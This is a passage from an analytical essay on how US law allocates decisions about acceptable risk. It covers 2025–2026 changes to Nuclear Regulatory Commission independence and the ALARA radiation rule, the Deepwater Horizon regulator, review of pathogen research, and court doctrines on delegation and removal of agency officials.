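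In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The law professors Rowell and Mathews explain in The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) that Congress was content to let the president direct promotion but believed that industry pressure and politics had harmed standards and licensing. It therefore made the NRC an independent agency, whose commissioners the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The 1974 law separated safety decisions from both promotion and the president, and a later government could undo one separation without undoing the other.

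The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ensure "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress did not define "adequate," so the commission had to. In 1986 it adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Accidents of all kinds killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal limited the added risk to about 5 in 10 million a year.

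Giving promotion and safety to separate agencies did not guarantee caution. In 1979, four years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. President Carter's commission on the accident found that the new agency had kept some of the promotional outlook of its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but the agency let it run for several more weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency, which had no mandate to promote nuclear power, had allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense.

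### What Congress changed

Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) think it is more often too strict than too lax, and by 2024 Congress largely agreed. The ADVANCE Act, which passed that year with large majorities from both parties, kept the standard of adequate protection but ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement. The new statement had to say that the agency would regulate in a way that is "efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

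This wording works somewhat like the floor in the delegation model, except that Congress attached no number to it. It does not require the NRC to make nuclear power grow. Refusing a reactor that is too dangerous is not an unnecessary limit.

The commission went slightly further in the mission statement it adopted in January 2025, which describes its work as "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. The NRC's chairman told senators in *Testimony of Ho K. Nieh* (2026) that Congress had made clear that the mission must enable such use, though the law's clause on the mission statement does not contain the word "enable". He defines enabling as matching rules to actual risks, adapting to new technologies, and adding flexibility where safety is maintained. His definition is close to what Congress wrote, but another chairman could read the word as an instruction to promote nuclear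 technology.

In 2019, long before the present administration's changes, Congress also ordered new licensing rules for advanced reactors. The NRC finished these rules, known as Part 53, in March 2026, almost two years early.

### What the President changed

In Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, President Trump blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without considering how this harmed the country. He pointed out that only two of the reactors the agency had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

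The order sets six national policies, which the NRC now cites as a guide for rewriting its regulations. Five are about expanding nuclear power or getting it sooner, including one to raise capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The sixth is to maintain the country's reputation for nuclear safety. Congress has never given the NRC a target for the country's nuclear capacity. Reaching 400 gigawatts by 2050 would take about 12 gigawatts of new capacity a year, or roughly a dozen large reactors.

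The order also requires the NRC to decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an old one within a year, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. It limits the hourly fees the agency can collect from applicants, which removes a possible reason to prolong a review. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that the commission had 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to revise its regulations.

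A separate order from February 2025 requires the NRC to send its draft rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs for review. These reviews take 70 days on average, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors. The office reviews each rule again before it becomes final. If the second review also takes 70 days, the White House has a rule for 140 days in total, while the public usually gets 30 days to comment.

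Three weeks after signing Order 14300, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner, without giving a cause. Hanson called this unlawful, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 the Supreme Court let presidents remove the heads of nearly all agencies like the NRC at will. Promotion and safety regulation, which Congress separated in 1974, remain in different agencies, but the president directs the Energy Department and can now dismiss any NRC commissioner. Nieh assured the Senate that the NRC's safety decisions are independent of the Energy Department. That may well be true, but the president, who has set both agencies the same target, could still pressure the NRC.

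For some reactors, promotion and safety oversight are no longer separate. The Energy Department both promotes demonstration reactors and judges their safety, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once did. It approves these reactors on its own authority, and the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation* (2026) reports that the department met Trump's target of having three small reactors running a self-sustaining chain reaction by July 4.

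### The radiation rule

For about 50 years, power plants, hospitals and laboratories that use radioactive material have had to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable," a principle known as ALARA. It applies even to doses below the legal limits of 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. For comparison, Americans receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.

ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe. A common estimate is that each rem adds about 5 in 10,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer. A worker who received the limit of 5 rem every year for 40 years would then have an extra risk of about 10%. Actual doses are far lower, and at 0.1 rem a year the extra risk over the same period would be about 0.2%. Workers therefore get much of their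 protection from something other than the limit, though ALARA may not account for all of it.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove the principle that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) from its regulations. Executive Order 14300 had directed it to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, and to consider fixed limits instead. Facilities would take specific measures that get stricter as the doses that might occur approach the limits. The NRC argues that "reasonably achievable" is so subjective that companies take excessive precautions and inspectors may enforce it unevenly. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Nieh told reporters the commission was removing ambiguity and the exposure standards would not change.

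The proposal would keep the numerical exposure limits but make them slightly less fixed. Workers could exceed certain annual limits if their total exposure over several years stayed low enough, and the NRC could vary the public limit case by case. The current rules already allow some exceptions, but the proposal would extend them just as the NRC is relying more on the limits.

The scientific argument for the change is also incomplete. The NRC criticizes the linear model, but the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* points out that the agency also finds no alternative ready for use in regulation. Suppose there is an even chance that the model is right about low doses and an even chance that they are harmless. Avoiding a small dose would then be worth half as much as the model implies, which would justify spending less on it but not ignoring it.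 There is also some direct evidence that low doses are harmful. Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States and found that deaths from solid cancers increased with dose, even among workers whose lifetime total was below about 10 rem.

The NRC expects the proposal to save industry about $9.5 million a year and regulators about $950,000, or roughly $10.5 million in all. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, one extra death a year would cancel almost all of this. On the linear model, that death would take about 2,000 rem spread across many people. If 50,000 workers each received an extra 0.04 rem a year, which is less than 1% of the limit, the savings would be nearly gone. (Economists would usually discount the deaths somewhat, because radiation takes many years to cause cancer.)

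It is unclear whether doses would rise even that much. Nieh expects little change at existing plants, where ALARA has shaped training and equipment for decades. He thinks the main benefit would be to help companies design smaller reactors faster, because they would know exactly what was required. The NRC's savings estimate leaves out benefits the agency could not quantify, so the proposal could be worthwhile if it sped up even a few reactors. But the case for it would then depend mostly on effects nobody has measured.

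### What has become final

The radiation proposal was still pending in early December 2026, so ALARA remained in force. Comments had closed on August 31, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). Several participants in a public meeting complained that this left too little time, according to ASNT (2026), a society for people who test materials, often with radiation. The Energy Department had already removed ALARA from its own rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to Pillsbury, another law firm.

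The NRC also missed the order's deadline for many of its other rules. In September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 15 rules under the order that the agency did not expect to finish until 2027. They include the radiation rule, which it expected to finish in February, and new rules on reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting. Nieh had warned in May that some rules might be late. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs*, he denied that the agency was rushing, arguing that people had discussed many of the changes for years.

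In October the NRC finished a rule that lets companies use test data from Energy Department and military demonstration reactors when they apply for commercial licenses. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The risk is that the evidence comes from a department that wants the reactors to succeed. That need not matter if NRC staff check the evidence properly, and ignoring good data would be wasteful.

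A second October rule speeds up hearings in which opponents challenge a license. Newsroom America reported that the NRC hopes to resolve most of these disputes in about a year and the simplest in six months.

In November the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced a rule that narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress created to advise on reactor hazards. The committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and on the issues that matter most for safety. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The change could give the experts more time for difficult questions, but somebody has to decide which questions are difficult before the experts have studied them. Conventional reactors can also have serious problems,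 such as the corroded lid at Davis-Besse.

| Change | Who ordered it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement on efficiency and benefits | Congress | In force |
| Part 53 rules for advanced reactors | Congress | Final |
| White House review of NRC rules | President | In use |
| Removal of commissioners at will | President, upheld by the Supreme Court | In force |
| Use of government demonstration data | President | Final |
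| Narrower role for the advisory committee | President | Announced as a direct final rule |
| Removal of ALARA | President | Proposed |

Congress asked for a more efficient regulator, but most of the changes that could weaken safety came from the president. Congress could have objected but largely hasn't. Legislators who supported the ADVANCE Act may be pleased with the results, so it is hard to say whether the NRC has drifted from their intent.

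### Has the risk of an accident risen?

Nieh told senators that regulatory uncertainty is a risk for investors, who will invest elsewhere if it is too high. The country then burns more coal and gas, and the pollution kills people. In a 2007 paper in The Lancet, Markandya and Wilkinson estimated that air pollution and accidents cause about 25 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity from coal in Europe and 3 for gas, compared with less than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. By these figures, each year of delay leads to about 200 deaths if the reactor would have replaced coal, and more than 20 if it would have replaced gas. The figures would be lower for the United States if its plants are cleaner, but an extra year spent on a license could still do more harm than the review prevents.

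This argument works only if the NRC is what stops reactors from being built, and the evidence for that is mixed. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that indirect costs such as supervising labor caused more than half of the rise in US construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Stricter rules can raise indirect costs, so the NRC may share the blame. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that increase. The two newest large reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion. Many of their problems arose after the NRC had licensed them, and a faster license would not have fixed most of what went wrong.

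Rowell and Mathews argue that accidents have become more likely since *Slaughter* and will remain so unless others do more to prevent them. They describe an agency that was already struggling to understand new kinds of reactor and a new statute, and now has less power to resist a president who wants faster licenses. They think its easiest course is to approve whatever it receives. They also think companies have relied on a cautious regulator for so long that many no longer know how to analyze their own risks. They do not claim that an accident is inevitable, and they hope that insurers, congressional committees and the companies themselves will make up for the weaker regulator.

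They don't estimate how much the risk has risen, and the NRC's record gives some reason for doubt. The agency was independent during Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse, so independence did not prevent bad judgment. Still, a commissioner who fears dismissal has more reason to accept a bad decision than one who merely sympathizes with a utility.

The accident record will not soon show whether the new policies have made reactors less safe. Suppose each of the roughly 95 US reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious core damage. The chance of at least one such accident in a decade is then about 9%. If the new policies doubled the risk at every reactor, it would be about 17%. Ten years without an accident would be likely either way, so it would be almost no evidence of whether the policies had increased the risk.

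Near misses are more common than accidents, so they are more informative. If equipment failures and other warning signs became more frequent per reactor, that would support Rowell and Mathews. If their rate stayed level while reviews became shorter, that would suggest some of the old caution was unnecessary. Researchers would need counts that don't depend on how closely the NRC inspects, because fewer inspections would find fewer problems even at a more dangerous plant.

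Researchers could use worker doses to test the radiation proposal within a few years. The Energy Department dropped ALARA about a year before the NRC expected to, so they can compare the change in doses at the department's sites with the change at commercial plants over the same period. If doses at the department's sites hardly change, critics of the proposal will have less to worry about. Unfortunately, the NRC also proposes to require reports only for worker doses above a threshold, which would make later increases harder to see.

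Insurance premiums are likely to understate the risk of a nuclear disaster. Reactor owners must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool, and Rowell and Mathews expect premiums to rise. But federal law limits the industry's total liability to about $16 billion, so insurers have little reason to charge for damage above that limit, which is the same problem that arises when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes.

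Any increase in risk so far is probably small for existing plants, which have long operating records and experienced staff. It could be larger for new designs, where reviewers have little relevant experience and the deadlines are tightest. The NRC (2026) has issued three construction permits for advanced reactors this year. Once those plants are built, people can see whether faster licensing led to cheap power or only made construction delays start sooner.

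### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and other payments, and enforced safety rules on drilling rigs. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. Many people, including the presidential commission that investigated the spill, blamed the agency's competing mandates. The commission thought revenue had come to dominate safety. Within 18 months the Interior Department had split the agency's work among three new bodies, one each for leasing, revenue and safety.

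In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of regulation, examines the popular view that giving regulators other jobs makes them perform worse. He first compares federal agencies, using performance ratings from the White House budget office under President George W. Bush. Regulators with other jobs did worse on average than those without. But the other jobs may not be the cause, because Congress may give several jobs to one agency when the work is hard to divide, and such work may be harder to do well in any case.

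Carrigan's closer study of the Minerals Management Service gives less support to the popular view that collecting royalties corrupted the agency's safety regulation. The officials who collected royalties and those who oversaw drilling worked in separate divisions and different cities. A 2008 scandal over gifts, drugs and sex with industry employees centered on a royalty office near Denver that had no responsibility for rig safety. If the popular view were right, there should be signs that the royalty division influenced the safety division, and Carrigan finds little sign of that.

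He thinks the agency favored production mainly because politicians and much of the public wanted it to. Congress let a long-standing ban on drilling off much of the coast expire in 2008, when gasoline was expensive. Three weeks before the blowout, President Obama proposed opening more of the coast to drilling. An agency that devoted itself to safety would have faced the same pressure for more oil.

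Carrigan's evidence that royalties were not to blame is strong, but his evidence about leasing is weaker. The division that enforced safety rules also ran the lease sales, so its managers had to serve both goals. Combining these jobs had some advantages. People who know which wells are dangerous can help decide where to allow drilling, and splitting the jobs means the new agencies have to coordinate across an additional boundary.

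The agency was also short of staff and knowledge. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Its rules neither required the pressure test that the Deepwater Horizon crew misread shortly before the explosion nor explained how to perform it. More inspectors and better rules might have helped under any structure. But a government that cares most about production has less reason to pay for them, so competing goals may have contributed to the shortage. Competing goals explain at most part of the spill, and probably less than the agency's quick breakup implied.

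### Research on dangerous pathogens

Some scientists alter viruses to learn which changes would let them spread more easily among people. The results might help others prepare vaccines or recognize a dangerous strain in nature, but an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. In the United States, much of the money for this research comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose main purpose is to advance medical science.

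NIH has an incentive to underweight pandemic risk, even if everyone there is conscientious. Grants produce papers and discoveries, which scientists and Congress notice, while nearly every risky experiment ends without an accident. The experts who judge a proposal often come from the same field and may need similar grants themselves. A laboratory could never pay for the damage from a pandemic, so liability gives it little reason to be careful.

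The risk is so uncertain that an agency can find a respectable estimate to support almost any decision. In 2014 Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that each year of such work on influenza in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. They multiplied this by the possible death toll to get 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had done some of the best-known experiments, replied that with his laboratory's precautions, an escape that spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier knew those precautions better than his critics did, but he also had the most to lose if the critics were right. Few people would want someone in his position, or his funder's, to decide alone which estimate to use.

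Under the US policy adopted in 2017, the funding agency decided which proposals a separate group at the health department would review. The group saw only a handful of projects, perhaps because few were dangerous, but the agency that selected them also wanted to fund the research.

The US policy of July 2026 adds a third-party body to review this kind of research. Reviewers from outside NIH have less reason to protect its grants. Their influence depends on who appoints them, who selects the proposals they see, and whether an agency can fund a project over their objections. Because the policy comes from the executive branch, a later president could weaken or replace the body without asking Congress.

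The Risky Research Review Act, a bill from Senator Rand Paul, would instead create a review board by statute. Federal agencies could not fund high-risk research on pathogens without the board's approval. The bill would separate promotion from risk review, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1974. NIH would continue to promote the science, while the board would decide whether the risk was acceptable. After *Slaughter*, though, a president could probably dismiss the board's members at will, so the board would be independent of NIH but not of the White House.

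A board with this power might also refuse too much, since its members would be blamed far more for an outbreak than for a vaccine that nobody developed. Including some members who understand the research's benefits could help, as long as they don't depend on NIH for grants. The board would have no authority over research without federal funding, so a company could still pay for a dangerous experiment that the board would have refused.

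## What do courts require when a legislature delegates a decision about risk?

If Congress passed the Risky Research Review Act, a university that lost a grant might sue, arguing that Congress had let the new board make a decision that only Congress could make. The argument would almost certainly fail, because US courts require very little of Congress when it delegates. They control agencies' decisions about risk mostly by other means.

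### The intelligible principle

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from passing that power on. In a 1928 tariff case, the Supreme Court held that Congress complies as long as it lays down an "intelligible principle" for others to follow. In practice, almost any guidance is enough. The Washington Legal Foundation (2022), an advocacy group, lists phrases that courts have accepted, including instructions to regulate in "the public interest" and to protect "the public health."

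The Supreme Court has struck down only two delegations to federal officials, both in 1935, according to the Federalist Society's *Revitalizing the Nondelegation Doctrine*. One let President Roosevelt ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but gave no criterion for when he should. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition" that industries had drafted for themselves.

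The doctrine came closest to changing a decision about risk in 1980, when the Supreme Court struck down a new workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukemia, by five votes to four. Two years earlier, the Labor Department had cut the limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It assumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe, so it chose the lowest level it thought industry could reach, without estimating how many workers this would save. Four of the five justices in the majority held that the department must first find a "significant risk" at the existing level. They feared that without this requirement the statute might give the department so much power that it would be unconstitutional. The fifth, William Rehnquist, would have struck down the statutory provision itself because he thought Congress had avoided the hard choice between lives and money.

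Justice Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be "significant", while a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline fumes might well be. These risks differ by a factor of a million, so the department had a lot of room to choose a threshold between them. It has since used a risk of one in a thousand over a 45-year working life as a guide.

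In the delegation model, this requirement sets the minimum risk that the department may regulate. It forces the department to tolerate small risks but doesn't force it to reduce large ones. In 1987, nine years after its first attempt, the department issued the limit of 1 part per million again. Because of the Court's decision, it explained the limit much better this time, estimating that exposure at the old limit for a working lifetime would kill about 95 of every 1,000 workers, and exposure at the new one about 10.

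### How much is too much?

In 1999 a federal appeals court tried to make the test stricter. EPA had set new limits for ozone and fine particles under the Clean Air Act. The court accepted the factors EPA had considered, such as the severity of the health effects and the number of people affected, but found no principle for deciding how strict the limits should be. If some harm remains at every pollution level above zero, the same factors could support almost any limit.

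The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this part of the decision in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001). The statute requires EPA to set limits "requisite to protect the public health," which the Court read as neither lower nor higher than necessary. Justice Scalia wrote that the Court had never required a statute to specify how much of a harm is too much. He also rejected the appeals court's suggestion that EPA could cure the problem by adopting its own principle, because choosing one would itself be an exercise of the forbidden legislative power. The appeals court upheld the same limits in 2002.

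So the Constitution does not require Congress to decide how much risk is acceptable. The word "requisite" bars EPA from setting a limit it considers too strict or too lax, but doesn't specify how to weigh a child's asthma attack against anything else.

The workplace safety statute may give even less guidance. For toxic substances, Congress told the Labor Department to protect every employee as far as feasible. For other hazards, such as unguarded machinery, the department may set whatever standards are "reasonably necessary or appropriate." In *Is OSHA Unconstitutional?* (2008), Cass Sunstein argued that this phrase is more open to challenge than any other in federal regulatory law. The department could use it to ban only large risks, require every feasible precaution, or weigh costs against benefits, and Congress did not choose among these approaches.

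Sunstein considered three responses. Courts could strike down the provision and hope that Congress would debate the question properly. They could read it narrowly, so that the department must address significant risks, ignore trivial ones and show that its rules are feasible. Or they could read it as requiring a form of cost-benefit analysis, which he preferred because the department would have to show its reasoning. But judges would then be choosing the principle, which doesn't fix Congress's failure to choose one.

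Courts have not struck down the provision. In 1991 an appeals court questioned a rule that makes employers lock off a machine's power during repairs, because the department claimed it could choose anything between no protection and the strictest feasible protection. The department then offered a narrower reading of the provision, and the court upheld the rule in 1994. Another appeals court upheld the provision in 2023 by two votes to one. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case, although Justices Thomas and Gorsuch wanted to.

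In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices of the Supreme Court declined to tighten the test. The Federal Communications Commission collects fees from phone companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit on the amount. The Court held that the statute's word "sufficient" set an adequate limit, because the commission may collect neither less nor more than the program needs. The fees are in effect a tax, and if Congress does not have to set a numerical limit on them, it is hard to see why it would have to set one for a risk.

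### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly gave it that power. The doctrine concerns how courts read a statute, not whether the statute is constitutional, so Congress may still delegate an important decision if it does so clearly.

In January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked a Labor Department rule that required employers with at least 100 workers to have them either vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The department had estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The Court reasoned that Congress had authorized the department to regulate dangers at work, not a danger that people face everywhere. The decision left about 84 million workers without a protection that the department thought they needed. On the same day, the Court allowed a vaccine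 requirement for staff at hospitals and other facilities that receive federal health funding. In both cases, the justices decided who had the authority to choose the protection, not whether it was worth the burden.

In his opinion in the tariff case, which Reason's *No Recipe for a Republic* (2026) quotes, Justice Gorsuch defends the doctrine by comparing Congress to someone who hires an agent. A private principal can take back authority from an agent who oversteps, but Congress usually can't, because the president can veto a bill that would do so. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. But if judges read a statute too narrowly, Congress can expand it with ordinary majorities and the president's support. Gorsuch therefore thinks courts should resolve doubts against the agency.

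His argument is more convincing about power than about risk. If a court wrongly denies an agency the power to control a danger, people remain exposed until Congress passes a bill, which is difficult. The doctrine also rarely applies when an agency leaves a danger alone, because doing nothing seldom requires claiming new power. It therefore tends mainly to leave the public with more risk, especially from hazards too new for Congress to have mentioned in an old statute.

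The doctrine's standing has been less clear since February 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Six justices held that a 1977 law on economic emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

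Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, as Reason (2026) reports, but that view got only three votes. The three dissenters had all supported the doctrine in a 2022 case about power plants, but did not think it ruled out these tariffs. The doctrine probably still has six supporters when an agency such as EPA makes a sweeping new rule at home, but it may not be enough to win a case against a president who invokes an emergency abroad.

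### Reading the statute and giving reasons

From 1984 to 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if the judges would have read it differently (*Chevron* deference). The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

*Loper Bright* matters less when Congress expressly leaves a decision about risk to the agency, as it often does. The Clean Air Act, for example, calls for limits that are requisite "in the judgment of the Administrator," the head of EPA. A judge decides what the administrator has to judge and whether the decision is within bounds, but does not choose the limit. *Loper Bright* matters more when a dispute is about what a word in the statute means. FDA reads "safe" to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and a judge would no longer have to accept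 that reading just because it is reasonable. FDA would probably still win, because it has read the word that way for decades and Congress has legislated on that understanding.

The law professor Christopher Walker thinks the change has made an old problem worse. Legal Theory Blog's *Walker on Delegation and Independent Judgment* (2026) reports that he and Jonathan Adler had already argued that presidents use broad, aging statutes for purposes that neither the original Congress nor the current one would approve. Now judges also decide what those statutes mean. If Stephenson is right that court decisions last longer than agency ones, a judge's mistaken reading could stay in force through several presidencies.

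Agencies must also give reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious." In the leading case, decided in 1983, the Reagan administration had canceled a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, which the government had expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It reasoned that most carmakers would install automatic belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court held the cancellation arbitrary because the agency had not explained why it didn't just require airbags. The government issued a new rule in 1984.

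Review of this kind can also stop an agency from being too cautious. In 1989 EPA banned most products containing asbestos, under a chemicals law with a somewhat stricter standard of review. An appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991, finding that EPA had not properly considered milder measures and that parts of the ban would cost $30 million to $40 million for each life saved. EPA did not ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 2024, after Congress had rewritten the law. The court may have been right about pipes and roof coatings, but its decision discouraged EPA for many years from trying to ban other chemicals.

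Courts are much more willing to review what agencies do than what they fail to do. In 1985, in a case brought by prisoners who wanted FDA to act against drugs used in executions, the Supreme Court held that judges should usually not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An official who worries about losing in court is therefore often safest doing nothing. When judges do review a decision, they check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its reasoning. An agency could give harm three times the weight the public would and still easily pass this test if it explained its decision carefully.

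### Who can fire the person who weighs the risks?

Congress also used to be able to shape such decisions by creating an independent agency, such as the NRC. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the president's power to fire such an agency's leaders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, courts at first applied that decision broadly to boards that make rules and decide disputes, then narrowed it in recent years.

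In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The commission's statute allowed removal only for the same causes as the NRC's. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that this restriction is unconstitutional and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

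Under the ruling, Congress still sets the goal, but the president can now fire, for any reason, the officials who weigh the risks in pursuing it. The president could already do this with the heads of FDA and EPA, so little changes at those agencies. The dissent lists agencies that could change a great deal, including those that regulate nuclear reactors and dangerous consumer products and one that investigates chemical disasters.

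Chief Justice Roberts defends the ruling on grounds of accountability. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, so if the president can't remove the commissioner either, nobody the voters choose is fully responsible for what the commissioner does. Roberts cites Alexander Hamilton, who argued that when several people share executive power, the public can't tell whom to blame. For the remedy, he quotes James Madison, who described a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officials to the president and from the president to the community. Roberts adds that independent agencies were never free of politics, because independence from the president often made them more obedient to Congress.

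Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, agrees that accountability matters but argues that some decisions also need continuity, expertise and distance from people who are owed favors. Presidents already chose the chairs of most commissions, influenced their budgets and could remove members who neglected their duties. She argues that the other safeguards fail without protection from removal. A law requiring members from both parties does little if the president can fire every member from one party, and the Federal Trade Commission now has only two members. She also points out that the Court had assured Congress it could protect these agencies' independence, and that Congress relied on this assurance when it gave them their powers.

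Both arguments fit the delegation model, in which an agency with full discretion and a bias of b causes an average loss of b². Suppose one president wants 0.3 more risk than the public does and the next wants 0.3 less. The loss is 0.09 under each, so the errors don't cancel out. A mixed commission that settles on a bias of 0.1 would lose only 0.01. But a commission captured by industry, with a bias of 0.4, would lose 0.16, and voters would have no quick way to replace it. The better arrangement therefore depends on whether commissions compromise and how often they end up with a large bias.

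The accountability argument is also weaker for many risks than for most policies. Voters choose a president for many reasons, and the safety of cribs or reactors is rarely one of them. Although they can punish a president for a disaster during the term, they can do little about a cancer that appears 20 years later or about a president who may not run again.

On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud. No president had fired a governor before in the central bank's 111 years, according to the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court held, by five votes to four, that the governors' job protection is constitutional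 and that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing before a removal takes effect. Roberts relied on a "tradition of central banking protected from political interference," as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026). That tradition goes back to the first national banks, which presidents did not fully control.

The Court did not say what counts as sufficient cause (Semafor, *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*), so a president could try again with better evidence and a hearing.

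The exception for monetary policy rests on history, but the practical reason for it applies more widely. A president facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates and leave the inflation to a successor, and can be tempted in the same way to speed up approvals and leave the accidents. Sotomayor asks why only monetary policy should get this protection, and the majority essentially answers that nothing else has the same history. An agency that Congress creates to control a new danger could hardly have such a history.

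### Gorsuch's remedy

Justice Gorsuch joined the majority in *Slaughter*, but he wrote separately about a problem the decision creates. Congress gave independent agencies broad power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it believed the president would not control them, and now he does. The administration has also exempted tens of thousands more civil servants from the usual job protections, so presidential control may reach well below agency leaders. Congress would need a veto-proof majority to take the powers back. Gorsuch concludes that the Court, which helped cause the problem, should fix it by seriously enforcing the nondelegation doctrine.

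He had sketched a stricter test in a 2019 dissent. Under it, Congress must make the policy decisions itself when it regulates private conduct, but may let others fill in details or find facts that trigger a rule. An agency could find out how many workers benzene kills, but Congress might have to decide how many deaths justify a limit. Whether Congress had to decide that would depend largely on whether courts treated the acceptable level of risk as a policy decision or a detail.

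Somin (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*, reports that Gorsuch gave a speech in the fall of 2026 deploring a situation in which "everything is an emergency." In a reply, *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, the environmental law scholar Dan Farber (2026) agrees that broad delegations for emergencies and national security invite abuse, but rejects Gorsuch's remedy.

Other scholars have given reasons to doubt this. Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg agree with Gorsuch that Congress has become too weak. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Huq & Ginsburg on Congressional Power* (2026), they attribute this to how Congress organizes its work and the incentives elections create, neither of which a court can change by striking down statutes. Torti (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch’s Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress*, wants Congress itself to respond by using its full authority over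 the bureaucracy.

*The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Structure of the Executive* (Froomkin, 2024) proposes aiming the doctrine at broad powers that Congress gives directly to the president. Froomkin thinks this would encourage Congress to delegate to agencies instead, which he considers much less dangerous. His distinction made good sense when he wrote, but it is harder to maintain after *Slaughter* because a president can obtain many of the same powers by replacing an agency's leaders.

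### Who sets the acceptable risk in Europe?

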